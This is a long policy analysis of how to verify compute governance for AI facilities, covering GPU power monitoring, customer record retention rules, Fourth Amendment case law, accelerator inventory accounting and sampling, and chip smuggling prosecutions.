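In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described software for recognizing AI jobs as untested against operators who disguise their work. By November, several teams had run such tests. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and fitted a monitor to recordings of permitted work. The monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches that contained forbidden training, including disguised training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, with a median delay of three seconds.

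These are strong results, but they come from a single chip running a small model, and they depend on an honest reference recording. If the operator trains a model while the inspector is recording supposedly permitted work, the monitor can later miss hidden training. The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if that rate held for 100,000 chips, inspectors would get about 11,000 false alarms an hour. They would probably have to ignore alarms from single chips and look for groups of chips that raised alarms together.

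*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a scheme in which the inspector hashes and timestamps all traffic into and out of a data center, and the operator must later show that its declared jobs match that record. The scheme does not cover machines the inspector doesn't know about.

Scher and Thiergart respond to the objection that the technology is immature by arguing that access can often substitute for it. Inspectors can count chips, install cameras and, if the operator allows it, read the code. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report, finds that states could probably verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, although some would require major investment. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) includes audits of the computing that cloud companies supply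 to customers among the methods a government could introduce in about a year, and rates the audits' likely effectiveness as medium.

Checking records against the machines shows more convincingly that the records are complete than that they are correct. To test completeness, an auditor can count chips and add up hours, which takes meters and staff time, and for rented machines can also compare the job records with the customers' bills. To find out what a job really was, the auditor has to read code that the operator has good reason to keep secret, or wait for tools that can check it confidentially.

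### Would a domestic operator go to such lengths?

Scher and Thiergart assume an adversary that may spend billions of dollars on evading inspection, and leave less capable ones to future work. They wrote their report at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for international limits on AI development. MIRI concedes in a footnote to its *Summary* (2026) of the report that some of the tools would be overkill for domestic regulation, because companies tend to be less adversarial than states and less willing to break the law. A licensed operator also risks losing its license, and a domestic regulator can ask a court for a search warrant, which is not an option against a foreign army.

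Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, whom prosecutors accuse of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme included setting out replica servers that didn't work, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines that had already left for China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. If the allegations are true, the serial numbers on display could have matched the paperwork. A power reading would probably have exposed the replicas, because they couldn't have drawn as much power as working servers.

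Cheaper checks are also more useful against a less determined adversary. Shavit assumes an operator that will break the rules only if it can still appear compliant, which seems to describe a company with a valuable license fairly well. A moderate chance of being caught might deter such an operator, even if it would not deter a state. Employees add to that chance because any of them might notice an undeclared project. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, but warn that automation could reduce the number of people who need to know about such a project.

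For a domestic license, chip counts, power meters and monthly totals look like a reasonable start, and Shavit's memory snapshots look excessive. Even these lighter checks would require more complete records than Egan and Heim's scheme, which covers only customers above a threshold. An operator would need to log every job, including small jobs and the operator's own, because any omitted job would add to the hours that the records don't explain.

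## The case for keeping few records

Cloud and hosting companies, privacy advocates and some civil-liberties lawyers want governments to require fewer records. They think operators should keep only the records needed for a specific purpose and delete them soon afterwards.

They made most of these arguments in 2024, when the Commerce Department asked for comments on its plan to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers. Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024) counts 522 submissions. The plan covered cloud companies of every size, so some of the objections are much weaker against a license for large AI facilities.

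### The hosting companies' objections

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents mostly small and medium-sized cloud providers, data centers, web hosts and domain registrars, complained that companies couldn't tell whether the rule covered them. The rule would apply to services on which customers can run software "that is not predefined", but Commerce didn't define the phrase, and the coalition feared that it could include every blog-hosting platform. Commerce's low estimate was that the rule would cover 25 companies, while the census category that the coalition considered a closer match has more than 17,000. With fines of up to $250,000 per violation, the coalition expected companies to collect too much information to be safe.

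It also pointed out that a rule about foreign customers would affect Americans, because a company can't be sure that a customer is American without checking.

Commerce estimated that each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The coalition cited a 2022 survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 on each review, or 13 to 115 times as much. The survey came from Fenergo, which sells compliance software to banks, so its figures may be too high. One of the coalition's members estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up the checks.

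Even the highest figure, $4,500 a check, would matter little to a large AI facility. The invented job in the sample entry used 344,064 accelerator-hours, which would cost the customer about $690,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. The check would add less than 1 percent. For a web host whose customers pay $20 a month, a $39 check would cost almost two months' revenue from that customer.

The coalition also expected American companies to lose customers to foreign competitors that ask for less information. Business customers would have especially strong reason to leave, because they would have to disclose who owns them and keep that information up to date. Amazon Web Services likewise warned that the rule would harm national security by "potentially driving customers to foreign cloud infrastructure providers" and to their own less secure machines (Friedman, 2024, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns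 over Commerce Dept. proposal*). Microsoft wanted Commerce to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*).

This objection is weaker now than it was in 2024, at least for AI chips. The November 2026 export rule binds foreign operators too and, as Morrison Foerster explains, still applies when the chips are part of a foreign-made product. But a German company that doesn't want to name its shareholders might still prefer an operator that keeps fewer records.

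Finally, the coalition doubted that identity checks would work, since attackers can use stolen identities or disguise their location. It cited a 2023 report by a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, which found that such checks would be unlikely to reduce foreign abuse of American infrastructure. But that finding concerns cyberattacks, for which a criminal may need only a cheap rented server, and renting 1,000 accelerators under a stolen name is harder.

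The coalition's alternative would be easy to evade. Companies could treat anyone who signed up from an American internet address as American, although the coalition notes that people can disguise such addresses. For foreign business customers, a company would have to ask about ownership at least twice around sign-up and then once a year, but it would comply even if the customer never answered, which would defeat a license meant to reveal hidden owners.

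### Data minimization

The privacy groups' case rests on data minimization, the principle that an organization should collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose and keep them no longer than that purpose requires. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes this a legal duty. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) told Commerce that the department's plan to keep foreign customers' details for two years after they left was inconsistent with the GDPR, which often requires companies to delete personal data they aren't using.

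The GDPR conflicts with retention duties only in some cases. It protects people rather than companies, so it covers a director's home address but not the number of chips a company rented. It also allows companies to keep personal data where EU law or an EU country's law requires it, so an EU country could include a retention duty in its licenses. An American duty would be more difficult for an operator with European customers, because this exception doesn't cover obligations under American law.

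CDT's argument that the duty is disproportionate is stronger. The duty would apply to every foreign customer, however small the risk, and the operator would have to keep payment details and the internet address, date and time of each login. CDT also explained that a duty to check documents in effect becomes a duty to store them, because an operator that has to prove to an auditor that it checked a passport will probably keep a copy. CDT wanted the rule to require companies to destroy such documents promptly once they had confirmed that a customer was American. Supporters of bank-style rules could accept this fairly easily, because those rules require banks to record only a description of the document.

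Privacy groups fear three things in particular: that someone will steal the records, that a court or government will demand them, or that a later government will find a new use for them. Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) predicts that companies with large stores of customer data will attract both cyberattacks and government orders. CDT worries especially about journalists and dissidents. A large AI facility will have few of them as direct customers, but it may hold the home addresses and identity numbers of many AI executives, and job records that a rival would like to see. (A regulator that holds copies can leak them too.)

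Records kept for one purpose can later be used for another, unless the operator has already deleted them. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, for example, bank records were meant to help with criminal, tax and regulatory investigations. In 2001 the Patriot Act added intelligence work against international terrorism, and customers who had opened their accounts under the old terms had no say in the change.

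Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, the government generally needs a subpoena, court order or warrant to make a company that sells computing to the public hand over customer details. CDT accepted that the act allows the retention duty, but argued that it bars routine reports on foreign customers who train large AI models. The reports on high-risk customers that Egan and Heim propose could face the same objection. Commerce can't override a statute with a regulation, so Congress would probably need to write an exception into any licensing law.

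### What the Constitution allows

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. Five Supreme Court cases show how it applies to records that a business holds about its customers. On the whole, they favor record-keeping duties more than privacy advocates would like.

In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld Bank Secrecy Act rules that required banks to record customers' identities and copy most checks above $100. The challengers had argued that the Act turned banks into government agents who seized their own customers' records. The Court called recordkeeping requirements "scarcely a novelty", since tax law already contained them, and noted that Congress intended officials to obtain the records only through "existing legal process", such as a subpoena. A licensed operator or its customers would therefore probably lose a challenge to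 a duty simply to keep customer files and job records. Reporting duties are more open to challenge, because Justice Powell, who voted with the majority, warned that a significant extension of the reports banks had to make would raise difficult constitutional questions.

*United States v. Miller* (1976) is worse for customers. Miller objected when prosecutors subpoenaed his records from two banks. The Court held that he had no Fourth Amendment interest in them because he had voluntarily revealed the information to the banks. According to the Tax Notes summary of the case, the banks' legal duty to keep the records made no difference. On this reasoning, a company that rents accelerators could not use the Fourth Amendment to stop an operator from handing over the company's customer file or bills.

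*Miller* strengthens the case for minimization because it leaves customers to rely on statutes or early deletion for protection. Congress responded with the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978, which generally requires federal officials to notify a bank's customer and allow time to object before obtaining records. But the act protects only individuals and small partnerships, so a similar law for computing would leave out most customers of a large AI facility.

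Operators have more protection than their customers. Los Angeles required hotels to record details of their guests, keep them for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. A hotel owner who refused could be jailed for six months. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the inspection clause by five votes to four, because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced punishment. The Court left the duty to keep the records in place.

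For a licensed operator, *Patel* seems to mean that inspectors can demand the job log but can't punish a refusal on the spot. This need not slow inspectors down much. The Court noted that officers can issue administrative subpoenas without probable cause, and that a review is required only if the owner objects. Export officials already begin with a request and can follow it with a subpoena. *Patel* doesn't protect the operator's customers, because the right to object belonged to the hotels, not their guests.

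A government might try to avoid *Patel* by treating AI facilities as a closely regulated industry, for which the Court applies a more relaxed standard. The Court has recognized four such industries: firearms dealing, liquor sales, mining and automobile junkyards (Constitutional Law Reporter, 2015). The majority refused to add hotels, partly because running one poses no comparable risk to the public. A government could argue that training powerful AI models does pose such a risk, and that a detailed licensing system shows how closely it regulates the industry. But Little, in *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required*, reads the decision as narrowing the exception for closely regulated industries. Even in those industries, inspections must meet further conditions, which the Los Angeles ordinance did not meet.

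Any delay for review gives a dishonest operator time to edit its log. According to Inside Privacy's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Ordinance Authorizing Warrantless Searches of Hotel Records*, an officer who reasonably suspects tampering may seize a hotel's registry during that delay. Seizing a paper register is easy, but a data center's logs may be on dozens of servers that the operator needs to run the facility. If the inspector already held a hash of the log (a short fingerprint that changes if the log does), the inspector could detect later edits without seizing the servers.

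*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited *Miller*. Police had obtained months of phone company records showing which cell towers a robbery suspect's phone had used, with about 101 locations a day. The Court held that this was a search. It distinguished location records from bank records because location records reveal so much about a person's life, and because people don't share them voluntarily in any ordinary sense, since carrying a phone is almost unavoidable.

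In *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), the U.S. Supreme Court extended this to the location history that Google stores for its users, even when police obtain only about two hours of it. *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail* (Macdonald, 2026) reports that the vote was 6–3 and that police can still get such data. The majority compared location history to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when stored on Google's servers.

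A customer's training data or model weights on rented machines look rather like those stored documents, so officials would probably need a warrant to obtain them. The operator's own record that an account used 1,024 chips for two weeks looks more like a bank record, so officials could probably get it with a subpoena. Login records are somewhere in between, because internet addresses can show roughly where an employee was each day. However, *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* concerned individuals and their phones, and it is unclear how far a company could rely on them. Even so, an operator would have good reason to store these types of record separately, so that it could hand over one without exposing the others.

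### The reply from supporters of records

Supporters of record duties reply that operators already keep much of this information, and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition's comments partly support this. The coalition acknowledges that companies collect customer details for payments and invoices. It also describes automated systems that detect abuse by comparing an account's usage with its past behavior, which requires stored usage metadata. But the coalition insists that cloud companies can't see what their customers are running. These claims are compatible, and they suggest that a duty to keep job records would be fairly easy to meet, but a duty to verify each job's purpose would not.

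Keeping the customer file is a larger change for operators. The coalition says that its members rarely ask who owns a customer, and that their sign-up systems can't check identity documents. Operators that do collect such information may delete it after a few months, while a license could require them to keep it for years.

Supporters of retention duties can answer that ordinary business practice can't be relied on to preserve records. Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act partly because some larger banks had stopped copying checks or were copying fewer, which left investigators without evidence. An operator could likewise stop keeping detailed job records to save money or because a customer asked.

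They also argue that a license can limit what happens to the records. It could allow inspectors to use job records only to enforce the license, require a court order for any other use, and make the operator delete the records on a fixed date. Privacy advocates have reason to doubt that such limits would last, given what happened to bank records in 2001. Putting the limits in a statute would make them harder to remove, but Congress could still do so.

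The case for deletion is stronger for some records than for others. A passport copy puts the person it identifies at risk for as long as it exists, and an operator loses little by deleting it after recording the result of the identity check. A record of which company used 1,024 accelerators in October 2026 contains almost no personal data and may be the only evidence of who trained a model. It makes sense to delete the passport copy within days and keep the usage record for years.

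## How long to keep customer files

Passport copies can be deleted early, but it is harder to decide how long to keep the rest of the customer file. It contains home addresses and payment details that could harm people if they leaked, but without it an investigator who finds a suspicious job has only an account number. Two American proposals from 2024 would have required operators to keep such records, one for two years and the other for seven. In 2025, the retention period for US sanctions records rose from five years to ten.

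### The proposed cloud rule

The most detailed list of what belongs in the file is in the Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal for cloud companies, which hosting companies and privacy groups criticized. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), as recorded in AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, would require a cloud company to collect each foreign customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email address and phone number before opening an account. The company would also ask where the customer planned to use the service from. A corporate customer would state where it was incorporated and name its beneficial owners, and any foreign owners would supply the same details about themselves. The cloud company would record the IP address, date and time of each login or administrative action.

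BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the notice announcing the proposal, explains that the bureau left out national identification numbers because checking them would be unduly burdensome. The list also has no line for a parent company, only for owners who are individuals, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company would give Singapore as its place of incorporation and name individual owners. The November 2026 export rule depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a government that copied the 2024 list today would need to add that location.

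The company would document how it verified each customer by keeping a copy or description of any document it relied on, the methods and results of other checks, and an explanation of how it resolved discrepancies. It would keep these records and the customer's identifying details for at least two years after the account was closed or last accessed. This avoids a flaw in the bank rules, which can let notes on an identity check expire while the customer still has an account. But it also means that the company would hold login records up to ten years old for a customer who stayed eight years.

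The proposal does not make clear which date starts the retention period if a customer stops using an account long before closing it. BIS asked for comments on whether a company should collect the information again when a foreign customer returns to an account after more than two years. That question suggests BIS expected some companies to have deleted files for accounts that were still open. For a license, "two years after closure" would be safer, perhaps with a duty to close dormant accounts.

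The proposal would also bar the company from sharing the file with third parties except where the law allowed, and require it to keep the file from employees with no need to know, by encryption or other means. Companies could still exchange information about threats with each other. A company could avoid the whole program, including the retention duty, by persuading Commerce that its measures against abuse were good enough. That exemption makes some sense for a rule about cyberattacks, but a licensing government that wanted to trace past training jobs would need every company to keep its records.

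As of late 2026, the rule is apparently still only a proposal. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal year 2026 lists the three rules that matter most to the bureau, on AI exports, copper tariffs and drones, but not the cloud rule. The cloud rule still seems to have a legal basis, though. It rested on two executive orders, and President Trump has revoked only the Biden order, which was the source of the reports on training runs and the duties of foreign resellers. The requirement for customer files comes from the other order, which Trump signed in January 2021, at the end of his first term.

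### California's seven years

California's legislature chose a longer period in SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) includes a section on companies that operate computing clusters, alongside its better-known duties on AI developers. The bill defined a cluster as machines on a fast shared network that could together perform at least 10^20 operations a second. It did not specify a precision, so the threshold could mean about 100,000 H100s at sixteen-bit precision or half as many at eight-bit, where the chip is about twice as fast.

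The duties began when a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, generally more than 10^26 FLOP costing over $100 million. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of its top speed would take about a month to perform that many operations. The bill was therefore much closer to a license for large AI facilities than Commerce's proposal was.

| | Commerce's proposal | SB 1047 |
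|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the file | US cloud companies of any size, and their foreign resellers | Operators of very large clusters |
| Which customers | Foreign customers, and US companies with a foreign beneficial owner | Any customer using enough computing to train a covered model |
| Beneficial owners | Yes | No |
| Payment and contact details | Yes | Yes |
| Business purpose | No | Yes |
| Internet address and time of each login | Yes | Yes |
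| Retention period | At least two years after the account is closed or last accessed | Seven years, with no stated starting point |
| Status in late 2026 | Proposed, apparently dormant | Vetoed |

The seven-year requirement was weaker than it looks. The bill required operators to keep "appropriate records of actions taken under this section" for that long, which could mean the customer's details or just a note that the operator had asked for them. A separate clause told operators to retain login records but gave no period. The bill was more precise about whistleblowers' disclosures, which developers had to keep for seven years from the date of each disclosure. A cluster operator's first violation would have cost at most $50,000, or 0.05 percent of $100 million spent on computing.

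It would be worth copying the clause that let operators ask corporate customers for company contact details instead of details that would identify an individual, because this reduces what a leak could reveal. The clause would suit the employee who manages the account, but not beneficial owners, who are individuals by definition.

### What the period should track

BIS said it chose two years to give police time to get the information if they suspected that an account had hosted a cyberattack. The bureau had in mind attackers who rent a server, use it and soon move to another. Their victims often notice fairly soon, so two years may be enough. But a secretly trained AI model may go unnoticed until someone releases it, steals it or uses it in a crime. No one has yet enforced a record duty of this kind on computing facilities, so there are no figures on how long it takes to discover violations.

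The time limit for prosecution is easier to measure, and sanctions law is the clearest example of a retention period that follows it. In April 2024 Congress extended the time limit for bringing civil or criminal cases from five years to ten under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most US sanctions, and the older Trading with the Enemy Act. To match, the Treasury's sanctions office (OFAC) increased the time people must keep records of transactions covered by its rules from five years to ten, effective March 12, 2025 (OFAC's *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (2025)). The ten years run from the transaction or, for frozen property, from the date it is released (RegAlert's *OFAC Interim Final Rule* (2024)).

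OFAC received only three relevant comments and changed nothing in response. One commenter asked for more time to buy storage, and OFAC replied that companies had already had six months. Another pointed out that an EU directive requires banks to delete customers' transaction records five years after the relationship ends. OFAC conceded that there could be "potential tension" between the directive and its own rule, but said it already considers conflicts of law when it decides how to treat a violation. A bank bound by both rules would still have to break one of them. The directive covers financial businesses, so a computing operator would not face exactly that conflict, but European privacy law could cause a similar one.

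The change in the law also weakens the case for the cloud rule's two-year retention period. Commerce planned to punish violations of that rule under the same emergency powers act, so the government could now accuse a cloud company of careless identity checks up to ten years after they took place. By then, the company could have lawfully destroyed the notes that proved it had been careful. Even when Commerce proposed the rule, the limit was five years, which was already longer than the retention period. A sensible operator would probably keep its notes for longer than the rule required so that it could defend itself.

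Advocates of data minimization can object that a limitation period is only the maximum time for bringing a case, and most cases may start much sooner. If 90% of violations came to light within three years, a ten-year rule would keep the details of thousands of innocent customers for another seven years to catch the remaining 10%. The objection is fair, and without figures on detection nobody can say how useful the extra seven years would be. But the government sets both periods, and if it allows ten years to bring a case while letting operators delete customer files after two, prosecutors will in practice have only two years to bring any case that depends on those files.

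A third possible basis for the retention period is how long the risk lasts. SB 1047 would have made developers keep safety plans and test results for as long as a model was available to the public, plus five years. That makes sense for a developer, which knows when it withdraws a model. An operator usually doesn't know what model its customer trained, let alone whether anyone still uses it, so it couldn't tell when the five years had started. The retention period for a customer file therefore has to start with an event the operator can see, such as the closing of the account.

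The danger from a given model may also fade as newer ones overtake it. If the largest training runs keep growing at the pace Egan and Heim cited, a leading run from 2026 will be small by the standards of 2030. That weakens the case for keeping files very long to prevent harm, but it matters less for keeping them to punish a violation or find out who helped a sanctioned company.

### One account under three rules

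Suppose the customer in the sample job record opened an account in March 2025, rented the 1,024 chips in October 2026 and closed the account in January 2027. In June 2030, investigators learn that the customer was a front for a sanctioned company. If renting the chips violated sanctions, the government has until October 2036 to bring a case, because the time limit generally runs from the violation rather than its discovery.

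| Rule | Operator may delete the file in | File in June 2030 | Compared with the October 2036 deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years after closure | January 2029 | Deleted 17 months earlier | 7 years 9 months short |
| Five years after closure | January 2032 | Available | 4 years 9 months short |
| Ten years after closure | January 2037 | Available | 3 months to spare |

Under the two-year rule, investigators would have to identify the customer from other sources. The operator's tax records may still contain invoices, and a bank that handled a payment in November 2026 would keep its record until November 2031. These records might show the name on the account, but not what the operator knew about who owned the customer. That knowledge is likely to decide whether the operator is at fault.

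The five-year rule works here if investigators ask for the file before January 2032. If the rule included a clause like the one in Part 762 of the export regulations, the operator could not destroy the file after they had asked. But if investigators discovered the front in 2033, they would have three years left to bring a case and no customer file. It also matters when the five years start. If the operator could count them from the day it made its verification notes, as banks can, it could have deleted notes from March 2025 in March 2030, three months before the discovery.

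The ten-year rule keeps a customer's file past the deadline for prosecuting anything the customer did through the account. A customer can't use an account after it closes, so any file kept for the full limitation period after closure will always outlast that deadline.

Ten years is not necessarily the right retention period for a license, though. Chip controls rest mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the 2024 extension did not cover, so the general federal limit of five years applies. If the same rental had violated only export law, the deadline would be October 2031 and a five-year file would be enough. If Congress wrote a licensing law, it could set the limitation and retention periods together. A cautious operator may already keep every file for ten years, because it can't tell in advance which ordinary-looking customer will turn out to be a sanctions case.

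### What banking shows about value and cost

The best evidence on whether such duties are worth their cost comes from two studies of banks by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) surveyed 5,257 investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies. More than 72 percent reported using Bank Secrecy Act reports in their work between 2015 and 2018, most often to find new suspects or expand existing cases. Agencies searched the database of these reports for about 133,000 cases in 2018, 31 percent more than in 2014.

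GAO also estimated that 11 banks each spent between about $14,000 and about $21 million on complying with the act in 2018. Compliance took about 2 percent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1 percent at each of the three largest. The sample was too small and varied to represent banks in general, but one would expect this pattern, since a small bank spreads its fixed costs over fewer customers. On average, verifying customers' identities accounted for 29 percent of the cost and reporting for 28 percent. The other 43 percent included training, systems and recordkeeping.

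GAO's later study, *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), gives a less favorable picture of the reports on cash transactions above $10,000. Banks and other businesses filed about 167 million of them in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, and law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4 percent in FinCEN's search portal during that time. That figure doesn't count reports that some federal agencies download into their own systems and open there. For 2023, GAO could count both kinds of access, and it found that agencies opened less than 3 percent of the decade's reports that year.

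Annual filings had grown by about 62 percent since 2002, and GAO thought inflation might be part of the reason. The Treasury set the $10,000 reporting threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it. If it had kept up with inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and there would have been at least 90 percent fewer reports in every year since 2014. GAO recommended that FinCEN reduce the number of unused reports, and FinCEN agreed.

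The two studies are compatible. Most investigators can find the database useful without opening most of its reports, and 5.4 percent of 167 million is still about nine million reports. An unopened report may also have deterred someone, though that is hard to show.

Neither study measured the value of records that stay with the company, as an operator's customer files normally would. An investigator can search FinCEN's database for a name without knowing which bank the person used, but to get a file from an operator, the investigator must already suspect that the person rented machines there. Investigators would therefore probably ask for far fewer than 5 percent of customer files. Such a low rate would not show that the files were useless, because an operator has to keep all of them to be sure of having the few that matter. GAO's access figures are better evidence against mass reporting to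 the government than against retention.

The cost figures are also of limited use for choosing a retention period. Most of the expense of a customer file comes from collecting and checking the information at the start, and the operator pays that whether it keeps the file for two years or ten. BIS put the cloud rule's total annual cost to industry at between $270,672 and $171.7 million, which it calculated by multiplying staff hours by wages. It didn't include storage, so a ten-year period would have produced the same estimate. Storage is cheap in any case. If each login entry takes 200 bytes, a customer who logs in 1,000 times a day for five years produces about 365 megabytes.

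The main drawback of keeping a customer file for extra years is that it is exposed to theft and misuse for longer, and this risk varies between the records in the file. The operator's findings about who owned the customer are mostly facts about companies, and investigators would need them in a case that surfaced late. Login records reveal much more about individual employees and are probably most useful soon after the event. A license could require operators to keep the ownership findings for as long as the government can prosecute and to delete each login record two years after the login.

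It could also require the licensing agency to record how old each file was when an inspector asked for it, and whether the operator had already deleted it. GAO's access figures don't include file ages, which a government would most want to know when choosing between two years and ten. If inspectors never asked for files more than four years old, the agency could shorten the period and let operators delete the older files. But an agency that started with two years and later found that it needed six could not recover files that operators had already deleted.

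## Accounting for every accelerator

An accelerator inventory that lists each chip separately is one of the easiest records to verify, because an inspector can go into the data hall and count the chips. To check who owns a customer, by contrast, an inspector may have to search company registers in several countries.

Operators already record each chip's serial number, rack and dates. A useful entry would also name the chip's supplier and its owner (often a leasing company or lender rather than the operator) and list every transfer. When the chip leaves for good, the entry should name the buyer or include proof of destruction. The operator should keep the entry even then, because without it an inspector can't distinguish a sold chip from one that never arrived.

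Serial numbers are usually printed on a label, which anyone can copy. Many newer accelerators also hold a secret cryptographic key, which they use to sign replies to identification requests. These signatures are much harder to fake, but Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract the key. They propose recognizing each chip by its hardware characteristics instead, and re-identified up to 100 percent of chips in small-scale tests.

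### From delivery to disposal

Suppose a facility receives 40 servers with eight accelerators each, and the clerk at the loading dock signs for 40 servers. If nobody scans the 320 accelerators' serial numbers, the inventory will repeat the supplier's packing list, including any mistakes or lies in it.

In January 2026, chip 4471 develops memory faults. A technician replaces it with a spare, and the server is soon running again with eight accelerators. Chip 4471 now sits unpowered in a storage cage, where monitoring software can't detect it. The customer and the billing department have no reason to care that one serial number has changed. Repairs are probably where honest operators' inventories most often go wrong, because the technician's priority is to restart the job.

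The operator sends a faulty accelerator to the manufacturer under warranty. The repair center may fix and return it, or keep it and send a replacement, in which case the inventory has to link the two serial numbers. Someone could hide the theft of a chip by recording it as "returned as faulty". But the repair center keeps its own record of what it received, so an inspector can compare the two records. Inspectors can rarely check a job record against an outside source in this way.

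If chip 4471 comes back repaired and works until 2030, the operator may sell or scrap it after that. A sales invoice may name only a broker, who can resell the chip the next day. A recycler's certificate may confirm the destruction of 600 kilograms of circuit boards without listing any serial numbers. The recycler could instead scan each chip before shredding it, with an inspector watching some batches.

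### The balance

Nuclear inspectors check stocks of uranium and plutonium with a simple equation, which would also work for accelerators:

Opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock = 0

The table applies it to an invented facility that starts a quarter with 100,000 accelerators.

| Item | Accelerators | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 100,000 | Count on October 1 |
| New deliveries | + 2,400 | Dock scans and suppliers' invoices |
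| Received from repair | + 560 | Repair center's shipping records |
| Sent for repair | − 600 | Repair center's receipts |
| Sold or transferred | − 1,200 | Contracts and buyers' receipts |
| Destroyed | − 160 | Recycler's certificates |
| Expected closing stock | 101,000 | Calculation |
| Actual closing stock | 100,960 | Count on December 31 |
| Unaccounted for | 40 | What remains |

The gap is 40 chips, or 0.04 percent, and much of it may have an innocent explanation. Suppose 24 of the missing chips were still on a truck from the repair center because a clerk had recorded their arrival too early. Another eight were listed on a recycler's certificate that nobody had entered in the inventory. That leaves eight chips, the number in one server, so the inspector should ask whether a whole server is missing.

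Forty missing chips are no threat by themselves, because they would need about 20 years to perform 10^25 FLOP if each matched an H100 and ran at 40 percent of its top speed. But if 20 facilities each lost 40 chips a quarter, 3,200 chips would disappear in a year.

The inspector also has to compare serial numbers, because totals can hide errors that cancel out. A gap of 40 could mean that 90 listed chips are missing and 50 unlisted ones are present. If someone replaced a new chip with an old one, the total would not change.

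Accelerators are easier to account for than nuclear material in bulk, such as powders and liquids, which inspectors have to weigh and sample. Some of the material sticks to pipes, and every measurement has an error. At a plant that processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, an error of 1 percent is 80 kilograms. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb, so the plant's records could show a gap ten times that size even if nobody had taken any plutonium. Inspectors can count accelerators one by one, as they do the fuel assemblies in a reactor, so any gap means a mistake or a loss. Nuclear inspectors do have one advantage, because radiation can help them tell real material from a dummy.

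The inventory supplies the capacity figure for compute accounting, so if it omits 500 working chips, an inspector will underestimate what the facility could have done. Even a perfect balance can't show what the chips computed, because it would look the same whether they trained a forbidden model, predicted the weather or sat idle. It also wouldn't reveal remote rental by a Chinese company, which the November 2026 export rule is meant to control, because the chips never leave their racks.

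### How many chips to check

An inspector doesn't need to examine all 100,000 accelerators. If a share *p* of the listed chips is missing and the inspector looks for *k* of them at random, then:

Chance of finding at least one fault = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If 0.5 percent of the recorded accelerators are missing and an inspector checks 600 at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is 1 − 0.995^600, or about 95 percent. The size of the facility hardly matters, so 600 checks would work about as well for a million accelerators. Small gaps are much harder to find this way.

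| Missing from 100,000 | Chance of finding one in 600 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.8% | About 300 |
| 500 | 95% | About 600 |
| 100 | 45% | About 3,000 |
| 40 | 21% | About 7,500 |

The formula assumes that the inspector picks each chip independently, so the 600 chips should come from 600 different servers. Checking all eight chips in each of 75 servers would be quicker, but thieves may well take whole servers. If 0.5 percent of the servers are missing, checking 75 at random gives only a 31 percent chance of finding a gap.

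Checking listed chips can't reveal unlisted ones, so the inspector should also pick some racks at random, read the chips' serial numbers and look them up in the inventory. Both checks need to come with little warning, and the operator should stop moving chips until they are over. Otherwise staff could carry the same chip from one hall to the next.

### False paperwork

Recent smuggling cases show that an inventory on paper isn't enough. In November 2025 the US Justice Department charged four people over a scheme that allegedly sent 400 Nvidia A100s to China. Prosecutors said the group bought the chips through a Florida company that called itself a realty firm but had never dealt in real estate. The group allegedly also tried to export ten supercomputers containing H100s, along with 50 separate H200s.

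A month later the department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s that they had exported or tried to export. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* values 1,700 H100s at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each. At that price, $160 million would buy 6,400 chips, but the real number was probably lower because H200s cost more. The owner and others had falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going. Prosecutors also alleged that other members of the network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company.

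The false records in these cases concerned the buyer, the goods or the destination. The replica servers alleged in the Super Micro indictment would also have put false evidence at the inspection site.

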